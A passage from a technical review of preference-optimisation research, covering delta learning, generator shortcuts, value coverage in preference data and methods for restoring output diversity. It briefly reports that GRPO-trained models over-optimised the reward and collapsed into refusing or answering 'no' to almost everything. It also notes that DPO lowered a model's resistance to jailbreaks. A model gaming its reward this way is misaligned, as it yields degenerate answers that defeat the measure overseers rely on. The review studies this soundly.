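The paper proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A student starts with weights θ₀ and trains to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ_c, over those of a less accurate teacher, θ_r. When the teachers agree on a label, the two terms in the loss cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student's weights in the direction

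$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between each model's weights and the correct ones, so that a higher cosine means a more accurate model. Because α_c is larger than α_r, the direction v points partly towards the correct weights, however poor both teachers are. It also contains some of the teachers' mistakes. The student improves if

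$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, e$$

where e measures how far the mistakes in v line up with the student's own. With thousands of weights, randomly chosen mistakes hardly line up at all. For an 80% accurate student and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 weights. Training also has to stop in time, before the teachers' mistakes build up.

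The result assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share many mistakes, which could make e large.

### Is chosen quality a ceiling?

These findings contradict the idea that DPO cannot produce a model much better than its chosen responses. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval, but the Tulu 3 model trained to prefer Qwen's responses scored 36.1, about the same as the best result in Pan and colleagues' table. Their own formula allows this, as the 80% example showed.

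In both studies, the quality of the chosen responses mattered. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them, the AlpacaEval score reached only 15.8. But once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the model being trained, using a better one did little to raise the average score across 11 benchmarks.

The studies seem to disagree more about the gap in quality between the paired responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have found little benefit from a wider gap because all their gaps were already past this point, but this is hard to check because they scored responses on a different scale.

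Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. The paper suggests that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than the trained model's own.

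Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the work to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pairs with chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected responses from s1-3B, both small models, worked about as well as pairs that matched correct solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones. When s1-3B wrote all the rejected responses, using stronger models for the chosen responses made little difference to results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved results in science and coding. Contrast may therefore matter more outside the training domain than inside it.

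Lee and colleagues also tested whether the chosen solution has to be correct. They used one model to write all the solutions and trained on all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Mathematics scores rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% for every combination, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They attribute much of the learning to the quality of the reasoning. For that to explain the gain from the reversed pairs, the wrong solutions would have to be reasoned at least as well as the right ones, which seems doubtful. Some other effect common to all four datasets, such as a change in style or length, could also explain the gains.

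Preference training made the Tulu 3 model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It resisted 90.1% of them before training, but only 74.7% after DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs and 79.1% after DPO on the original Tulu 3 data. Both trained models still refused about 96% of plain harmful requests. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests that the Qwen pairs trained the model to be less resistant, because Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. But resistance also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pairs, where the model that wrote the chosen responses was the harder one to jailbreak. The paper also suggests that the Tulu 3 prompts rarely bring out useful differences in safety, and this explanation fits all of these results better.

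### The bias of a single pair of generators

Using a single pair of generators encourages the shortcut that He and colleagues suspected, in which the policy learns to recognise a generator's style. Pan and colleagues' formula treats differences in style the same way as differences in quality. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the rejected generator in 30%, independently of quality. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies its odds of using bullet points by 3.5, whereas the odds of a good response rose by a factor of only 1.6 in the earlier example.

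Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine this bias. They ask how often someone could pick out the chosen response by looking only at one irrelevant feature f, and guessing when the feature gives no clue. If the two generators show the feature with probabilities p_c and p_r, the answer is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

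For the bullet points, this gives 65%. Collecting more pairs does not reduce the bias, which can also be present when the overall rates are equal. If one generator uses bold text in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of chat answers, and the other does the reverse, their overall rates are the same in an equal mix of the two subjects. Within each subject, whether a response uses bold text still identifies the chosen response 80% of the time, and a model can easily distinguish mathematics from chat.

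A second proposition covers pools of generators in which a judge picks the winner on quality alone. If the feature is unrelated to quality, it predicts the label no better than chance. But if better models also tend to write longer answers, pooling does not remove the bias. Two equally good generators would satisfy the proposition as well as twenty, so the number of generators matters less than whether a generator's identity predicts the label.

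Curci and colleagues took a dataset of judged responses from many models, built for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a single pair of generators, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. Averaged over five such pairs, DPO on the new data lowered the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model's average score by 0.14 points, while DPO on the original data raised it by 4.80.

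The data contained obvious shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. For answers to GSM8K questions, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features perfectly separated one pair of generators. During training, models given single pairs learned to rank the chosen response higher about 27% more often than models given the original data, but their benchmark scores improved less.

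This fits the idea that the models learned the generators' styles, but does not prove it. The judges' labels may be harder to learn simply because judges choose inconsistently. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and train again, which would have been a direct test.

### More generators without a judge

Instead, they increased the number of generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance, drew the two responses in each pair from different tiers, and always treated the higher-tier response as the preferred one. The table shows the change, in points, in the average score over seven benchmarks.

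| Trained model | Original data, with a judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with the average single pair, but most of the improvement came from IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions such as word limits. Without IFEval, two models did better with nine generators and two did worse.

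Variety may not have caused the improvement. Most of the nine models were not in the single pairs, so response quality and the gaps between responses changed too. The design also leaves much of the shortcut in place, because top-tier models always write chosen responses, bottom-tier models always write rejected ones, and every pair includes a model from at least one of these tiers. The judged data may do better partly because a judge can prefer either generator's response.

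### More responses or more prompts

A developer who can label only a fixed number of responses must also choose between more responses to each prompt and more prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. The study kept the total at 48,000 labelled responses, with two responses to each of 24,000 prompts, three to each of 16,000 or four to each of 12,000. LLaMA-7B was then trained either on the full ranking of the responses or to imitate only the best one, and a separate reward model scored the results.

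| Responses per prompt | Training on the full ranking | Imitating the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 3 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
| 4 | 57.50 | 56.13 |

Four responses also beat two with a smaller model and with a budget of 6,000, and GPT-4's judgments agreed.

Variety is only one possible reason for the improvement. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, which would explain why imitation improved as well. Ranking four responses also gives six comparisons, so the same budget produces 72,000 comparisons instead of 24,000. The extra responses came from two additional models, and a reward model ranked all of them, so the experiment did not spend a human labelling budget.

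*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a newer theoretical analysis, considers how to divide a sampling budget between prompts and responses during reinforcement learning. If every response takes the same compute, its error bound strongly favours new prompts over more responses to old ones. In practice, another response to the same prompt takes less compute, because the model has already processed the prompt. The best number of responses per prompt then grows with the two-thirds power of the compute needed to read a prompt relative to writing a response, so if reading a prompt took eight times as much compute, the best number would be four times as large. The bound covers sampling error but not the benefit that Song and colleagues may have measured, which is that a larger candidate set is more likely to contain a very good response.

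Studies also disagree on which prompts to use. He et al. had five models answer each prompt and got the best results from prompts where the scores varied little. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) instead recommends prompts for which preferences between pairs of responses vary most. Training on the top 10% of prompts by this measure beat training on the full set of human-labelled pairs, even when the full-data run was stopped at its best point.

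### Which findings conflict

The results conflict most clearly on whether a single pair of generators can replace judged responses from many models. A single pair was enough for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but the approach failed for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, even though all three had only had supervised fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 with the Qwen 2.5 pairs and 54.8 with its original data. The size of the trained model might explain the conflict, but so might the generators, since Curci and colleagues did not use the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked well. Their results were also sensitive to the learning rate, and single pairs needed lower rates than the original data. Testing the Qwen 2.5 pair on the 1-billion-parameter model would help settle the question.

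The disagreement about prompts is harder to judge because the two studies measure variation differently. He et al. compare the scores of responses from different models, so a prompt with high variation may simply be one that the weaker models fail. A prompt can have little variation of this kind and still produce some clear preferences.

Other differences come mostly from the tasks. Higher-quality chosen responses made a large difference on AlpacaEval but a much smaller one on mathematics, where Lee and colleagues' model was already strong.

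## Experiments on learning human values from similar candidates

Most of the experiments on generators and response quality measured general helpfulness. A judge can usually find some difference in helpfulness between two responses, but the responses may express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but a dataset of only secular answers cannot record this difference in preference.

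The study appeared in July 2025 and was revised in February 2026. It compares what people want from a chatbot with what models write, then tests whether the gap prevents a model from learning.

### What 15,000 people preferred

The study describes values on two axes, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance and environmental protection.

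The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. For each one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote several short answers reflecting different values. The researchers picked one answer from each end of an axis and one balanced answer, and added the model's default answer to make a set of four. About 70% of the sets varied along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, and the rest varied in individualism or views on gender roles.

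The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each sample to the national population. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose a favourite answer to each. A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A person's position on each axis was the average score of their choices.

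In all five countries, scores centred near the balanced point, with many people in each of the four quadrants. The countries were similar, so most of the disagreement was within them. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

### How 21 models answered

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o judged which end of the axis each answer leaned towards, compared with the balanced answer. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on the hand-labelled survey responses, depending on the language and axis.

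In English, nearly all the models scored in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41% of the human scores were at or above both.

Participants chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, with the other countries in between, so the 41% figure doesn't mean that the models' answers would satisfy only 41% of people. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, which gave participants two options on that side. Including these choices shifted human scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

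The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between people and models. After the default choices are removed, a typical American's score on each axis is based on about three answers. Even if everyone had the same tastes and chose each of the three written answers a third of the time, scores based on three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they vary less by chance. The judge also had to pick a side unless its two readings were tied, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored a full 1. Neither problem explains why the models nearly always leaned the same way.

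The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The pattern may not extend to every subject either. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values behind clinical decisions and found that they differed by an average of 0.100 among models and 0.114 among physicians, with widely overlapping intervals. That study used newer models and a different task, so it does not contradict the survey, but it is a reason not to assume that models always share the same values.

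### Sampling four answers or asking for four

For preference data, it matters most whether a candidate set includes a response expressing a given value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this as the share of four-response sets that did, which is a simpler notion of coverage than the probability ratios used in the theory. They sampled each model four times at a temperature of 1. Averaged across models, 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer.

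Raising the temperature did not reliably diversify the values expressed in the responses, because more random word choice can leave those values unchanged. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four sampled replies began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. A judge can still pick a winner from candidates this similar. In *Beyond Preferences*, which used two temperatures for variety, the judge failed to decide in only about 25 of 4,000 cases. A low rate of ties is therefore little evidence that the candidates express different values.

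The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to make similar responses less likely to appear together. A single prompt asked a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," without naming any values. With this prompt, 60% of sets contained a traditional answer and 53% a survival answer.

A developer would need far more independent samples to get the same coverage of traditional values. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in a set of four would imply a chance of about 4% per response, and reaching 60% would take 23 samples. But traditional answers are more likely for some prompts than for others, so it would take even more.

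Negative correlation may not have caused the improvement, because asking for diverse values might make every response more likely to express an unusual one. If each response independently had a 20% chance of being traditional, coverage in sets of four would also be about 60%. The researchers could have checked this by asking for one answer at a time from a randomly chosen point of view. The distinction may not matter much to a developer who only needs better candidates.

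### Training on three sets of candidates

The training experiment used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own opening messages and rated answers from up to four models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used 5,463 of these messages for training and 608 for testing, with candidates from three sources:

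- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently at a temperature of 1
- the original PRISM answers, sampled from 21 models at the same temperature
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, asked for several answers with diverse values

The 21 models in PRISM are not the 21 in the survey, some of which did not exist when PRISM came out in 2024.

The researchers discarded the human ratings and had GPT-4o label the candidate responses according to one of the four values at a time. GPT-4o compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The response with the most wins became the chosen response, and the others became the rejected ones. If several responses tied for first, the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

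They then tried to teach each value to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompt steering put ten training prompts and their chosen responses into the model's instructions. The other three methods were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, either alone or followed by DPO or GRPO. The same judge compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows the average win rate of the six fine-tuned models for each value.

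| Value to be learned | One model, sampled | 21 models, sampled | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

With diverse candidates, 17 of the 24 fine-tuned models had win rates of at least 70%, and the highest was 96%. With ordinary samples from one model, only one of the 24 exceeded 62%. Candidates from 21 models raised the average for survival values to 62%, but asking one model for diverse answers worked much better.

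The comparison between the two Llama datasets is close to a fair test of the claim about narrow candidates, because the prompts, generator and judge are the same and only the way of producing the candidates changes. The comparison with PRISM's 21 models is less controlled, because those models are older and their answers were limited to 256 tokens.

Diverse candidates also improved learning of the values that the models already favoured. With DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate for self-expression rose from 68% to 96%. Teaching a model to express such values more strongly therefore requires giving the judge some answers that express them less, so that the pairs contain a contrast.

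Prompt steering was less consistent. With ten examples from the diverse dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model won 43% of comparisons on survival values, down from 49% with examples from the 21 models. This is the one exception to the paper's statement that negatively correlated sampling improved results for every method and value.

### Why on-policy sampling did not fill the gap

Averaged over both models and all four values, GRPO's win rate with ordinary Llama samples was only 53%, even though GRPO samples new responses from the policy and can reward a traditional answer that the dataset lacks. GRPO started from a model fine-tuned on the same narrow candidates and sampled four responses per prompt. If all four expressed the same values, there would be little for the reward to reinforce. Iterative training is also limited by this problem of rare responses.

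The one partial success was for traditional values, where the 70-billion-parameter model went from 50% after fine-tuning to 62% after GRPO. It seems to have found some useful responses, but the diverse dataset gave 79% with the same KL penalty.

To keep models from degenerating, the researchers used a penalty β of 0.4 for several runs with ordinary candidates and only 0.05 or 0.1 for the matching runs with diverse ones. A stronger penalty would lower the win rate even if the candidates were equally good, but the gap remained where β was equal. At a β of 0.1, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on traditional values was 51% with ordinary candidates and 83% with diverse ones.

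### Missing candidates or arbitrary labels

The results fit the weaker form of the support theorem, under which training gives no direct signal about behaviour absent from the pairs. But the ordinary datasets probably contained some of the rarer values. If the 15% coverage on everyday prompts also applied to PRISM, about 800 of the 5,463 training prompts would have had a traditional candidate. PRISM encouraged people to discuss their values, so the true number could be higher.

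Arbitrary labels may have diluted the effect of these examples. When none of the candidates differed on the relevant axis, the judge returned ties, but the researchers still marked one response as chosen. Most of the dataset could therefore have taught the model nothing about the target value. Developers often avoid this by discarding sets without a clear winner, as the LLM-jp-4 team does for its safety data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did not test such a filter. Comparing a model trained on only the few hundred informative sets with one trained on an equal number of sets from the diverse dataset would show whether the informative sets were too few to teach the values or were diluted by the arbitrary labels.

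If either explanation is right, ordinary sampling would waste annotators' time, since most of it would go to comparisons that provide no information about the preference in question.

### What the judge rewarded

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the trained models. The researchers defend this choice by saying that the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. For that purpose, the judge's mistakes do not undermine the finding that training with ordinary candidates failed. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge's accuracy was 86% for the traditional axis and 78% for the survival axis, with half credit when only one of the two labels, the judge's or the human's, was a tie.

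The success with diverse candidates is harder to interpret, because a model can score well with this judge without recognisably expressing the value. During GRPO with the PRISM candidates, models trained towards traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusals, and with a weak KL penalty some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers call this over-optimisation of the reward and strengthened the penalty to prevent it. The less extreme models may have learned some of the same ways to raise their scores.

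Prompted diversity can also encourage caricature. When the researchers asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on ordinary samples gave a long, balanced answer whichever value it was meant to learn. After training on diverse candidates, the secular-rational version called the superiority of organic food "a myth". The traditional version answered as a "budget-conscious consumer" shopping for a family, a role that does not obviously express a traditional view. Answers like these differ clearly from the original model's, but the researchers did not measure whether they were still accurate or helpful, or ask people who hold the values whether they preferred them.

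The researchers also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. They asked for diverse values and then tested two broad dimensions of values. The same prompt might do little for preferences about humour, caution or how to handle dangerous requests. All the test prompts also came from PRISM, so the experiment measures whether a model can learn a preference, but not whether it keeps that preference in an unfamiliar domain.

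### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five survey countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four responses. In the first turn of a conversation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three responses together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together. The researchers instructed it not to open responses with phrases such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", which should reduce the role-playing seen in the training experiment.

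At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same responses. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. But they marked only their favourite of the four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Because one Llama model wrote all the responses, a policy can't take the shortcut of learning to recognise which model writes the chosen ones, but the dataset contains only views that this model can express when asked.

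The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. All of them had to know some English, many had degrees, and 69% of those in India were men. People over 55 often needed video-call help to use the software. The researchers therefore also released subsets with 2,215 people in total, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education.

Other researchers have started to use the data. *MixDPO* (2026), for example, uses the English portion to compare its training method with DPO. It does not repeat the comparison between ordinary and negatively correlated sampling, and no one appears to have independently replicated that comparison.

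*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), scored how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with claims made by the user. Milli and two others who worked on the original study also contributed to this paper. In Community Alignment, the chosen response and the one it was compared with were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, against 52% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 40% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Asking for diverse values thus seems to have produced relatively little variety in whether the model agrees with the user, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that generated the responses.

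When the paired responses differed, people chose the more agreeable one 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% of the time in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may partly explain this gap, because Community Alignment encourages annotators to think about their values, while Chatbot Arena only asks which response they prefer. The preferences a model can learn may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question as well as on the candidate responses.

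Other criticism concerns the goal. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that developers should not make it their main aim to train models to share the values of, say, a devout traditionalist or a techno-optimist, though it accepts that they can do so cheaply. It would put accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness first. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do not recommend deploying models trained towards a single value either, and used them only to test what a model could learn from the candidates.

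## Experiments that build variety into the training pairs

The experiments on human values used varied candidates to teach one chosen preference. Other researchers make variety itself the goal, because they want to reverse mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Most of them mark the more unusual of two acceptable responses as the chosen one. How well this works depends partly on how they measure variety.

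### Measuring how much responses differ

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each response shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. Embedding measures turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the similarity between the lists.

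In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) argue that such measures often miss what matters to users. Their benchmark counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts the responses to a prompt into groups of equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the score. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

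Suppose two models each answer the request "Name one style of combat sports" three times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Boxing. | One style of combat sports is boxing. |
| Second reply | One style of combat sports is boxing. | One style of combat sports is judo. |
| Third reply | Boxing is a combat sport. | One style of combat sports is karate. |
| Distinct words | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
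| Different answers | 1 | 3 |

Judged by wording, Model A looks more varied, although its replies mention only boxing. Both models use nine different words, but A has a higher ratio of different words to total words because its replies are shorter. Longer texts repeat common words, so short responses score higher on most word-based measures.

Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random text of the same length would contain. It would still rank A above B, because a few words drawn at random from a large vocabulary rarely repeat. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) uses another correction, Diversity Decile. It ranks a story against others with the same number of words, using 800,000 stories from two models, and scores it from 0 for the least diverse tenth to 9 for the most diverse.

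### Choosing an unusual response that is good enough

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only the rule for selecting pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model in training writes a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores each response.
3. A threshold ρ defines two groups. The good group contains responses whose scores lie within ρ per cent of the pool's range from the top, and the poor group contains those within ρ per cent from the bottom.
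4. The most unusual response in the good group becomes the chosen one, and the least unusual in the poor group becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

"Unusual" can mean that the model was unlikely to write the response, that the response's words are rare in the pool, or that a language model picked it as the most different. In this invented pool of names for a grey horse, it means that the model was unlikely to write the name.

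| Response | Score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Silver Mist | 10 | 40% |
| Luna | 9 | 25% |
| Teazle | 8 | 1% |
| Oolong | 6 | 0.5% |
| Horse | 2 | 5% |
| Xx | 0 | 0.1% |

With ρ at 30%, the good group contains every response that scores at least 7, and DivPO chooses Teazle. The poor group contains Horse and Xx, and DivPO rejects Horse because it is more common. With ρ at 0, DivPO pairs the best response with the worst, which would have reinforced Silver Mist, already the most common answer. At 50%, DivPO chooses Oolong, which is less common than Teazle but scores lower. The pool contains only names the model already writes, whatever the threshold.

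Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Averaged over the three attributes, unique values made up 24% of its valid answers, compared with 20% after DPO and 46% after the better version of DivPO. When the model kept generating new pairs during training, the share fell to 9% with DPO and rose to 54% with DivPO. These figures understate the gain over the starting model, because only 46% of that model's 10,000 answers were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so they did not test whether the result holds for other requests.

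A second task, tested on 1,000 new titles, asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's word lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. The advantage shrank when the original Llama model expanded the lists into full stories. Stories from the original model's own lists had about 766 distinct words per title and a reward of 0.161. Stories from DivPO's lists had 737 distinct words at a reward of 0.163 and 784 at 0.160. At similar quality, DivPO's stories were about as varied in wording as the original model's, while DPO reduced the number of distinct words to 708.

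### Unusual responses that are merely shorter

When Deshpande and colleagues applied DivPO's selection rule to short stories, using entropy as the measure of diversity, the chosen responses were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A policy trained on such pairs could learn to write shorter stories instead of more varied ones.

Their own method, Diverse-NS, controls response length. A model writes a five-sentence story containing three given words, then redrafts it under instructions to avoid common repetitions. The redraft becomes the chosen response if its entropy is higher than the original's, its reward is higher than both the original's and the median for first drafts, and its length is within five words of the original's. The researchers kept 3,000 of 200,000 pairs.

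The models were trained only on stories but also tested on inventing people, which gives a small check of whether variety carries over to another task. With Llama-3.1-8B, Diverse-NS raised the share of unique birthplaces in 100 answers from 33% to 42% and the share of unique jobs from 41% to 49%, while DivPO lowered them to 31% and 39%. With only 100 answers per model, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The pattern was also less consistent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose share of unique jobs rose from 52% to 61% while its share of unique birthplaces fell from 31% to 27%. Still, DivPO's large gain on this task in its original paper seems to depend on training on the task itself.

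Diverse-NS slightly lowered the reward for Llama's stories, from 0.145 to 0.141, and slightly raised it for OLMo's. Although the stories in each training pair were matched for length, the trained models still wrote longer stories than before. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the selected pairs contained too many long stories.

### When the judge and the loss favour common answers

Varied candidates may not be enough if the judge prefers familiar text, a preference that *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias. The paper models the judge's reward as the response's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model, which has only had pretraining. A larger α means a stronger bias. In 6,874 pairs where human raters had found both responses equally correct, the raters still tended to call the more probable response more helpful.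 The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

When the base model is also the reference model, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with this reward raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6, and the trained model tells the first joke 92% of the time. Adding more jokes to the candidate set would not stop the reward from favouring jokes the base model already tells more often.

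Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty instead, because it leads a model to overweight majority opinions. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward advantage of 0.41. When the reference model writes A and B equally often and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time.

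The KL penalty has two parts. One keeps the policy near the reference model, and the other rewards entropy, or spread. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight. If λ is the weight on entropy, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\lambda}\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

With λ at 1, the policy in the example would write A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. The researchers report more varied output, better-calibrated probabilities and higher accuracy on hard problems when the model gets many attempts. They changed only the training objective, so the candidates do not account for all of the loss of output diversity.

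*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for novelty during reinforcement learning. A small network predicts the language model's internal state after each new token. The bonus grows with the network's prediction error, but the most probable token never gets one. As the network learns, the bonus for familiar continuations disappears. Unlike exploration bonuses designed with regret bounds, this one comes with no guarantee of finding a better response.

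On a summarisation task with Gemma-2B, the distinct n-gram score was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.21 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.28 with the curiosity bonus. The average reward was no lower with the bonus. The bonus recovered about 37% of the lost variety in wording, but only about 18% of the lost variety as measured by embedding similarity, so much of the new variety may be paraphrase.

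### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is also the name of a prompting method that requires no training. The user asks for several responses together with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The rationale is that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

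Like negatively correlated sampling, the method has a model write its answers together, and a developer could use it to produce candidates. The probabilities may not be what makes it useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions, 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 93.8% coverage with probabilities and 92.4% without. For GPT-4o, coverage was 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without.

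Showing a model its earlier answers may increase variety more than asking it to be novel. In *NoveltyBench*, telling models in the system prompt to give novel answers had little effect. When the researchers instead kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three large models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. The models could therefore produce varied answers but rarely did so in separate conversations. It remains unclear whether preference training can produce this variety without a special prompt.

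### Recovering answers from the base model

DivPO and Diverse-NS take their candidates from a model that has already been through post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) argue in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* that such a model may now write many valid answers too rarely for any selection rule to find them. Their method, ReDiPO, also samples the base model.

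For each of 5,535 open-ended prompts, the base model and the post-trained model write 16 responses each. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, with instructions to keep the content. This should remove the shortcut that He and colleagues found when the chosen and rejected responses come from visibly different sources. The method then discards unsafe responses and those with rewards well below the post-trained model's average. It scores each remaining response by how far it is from its nearest neighbour:

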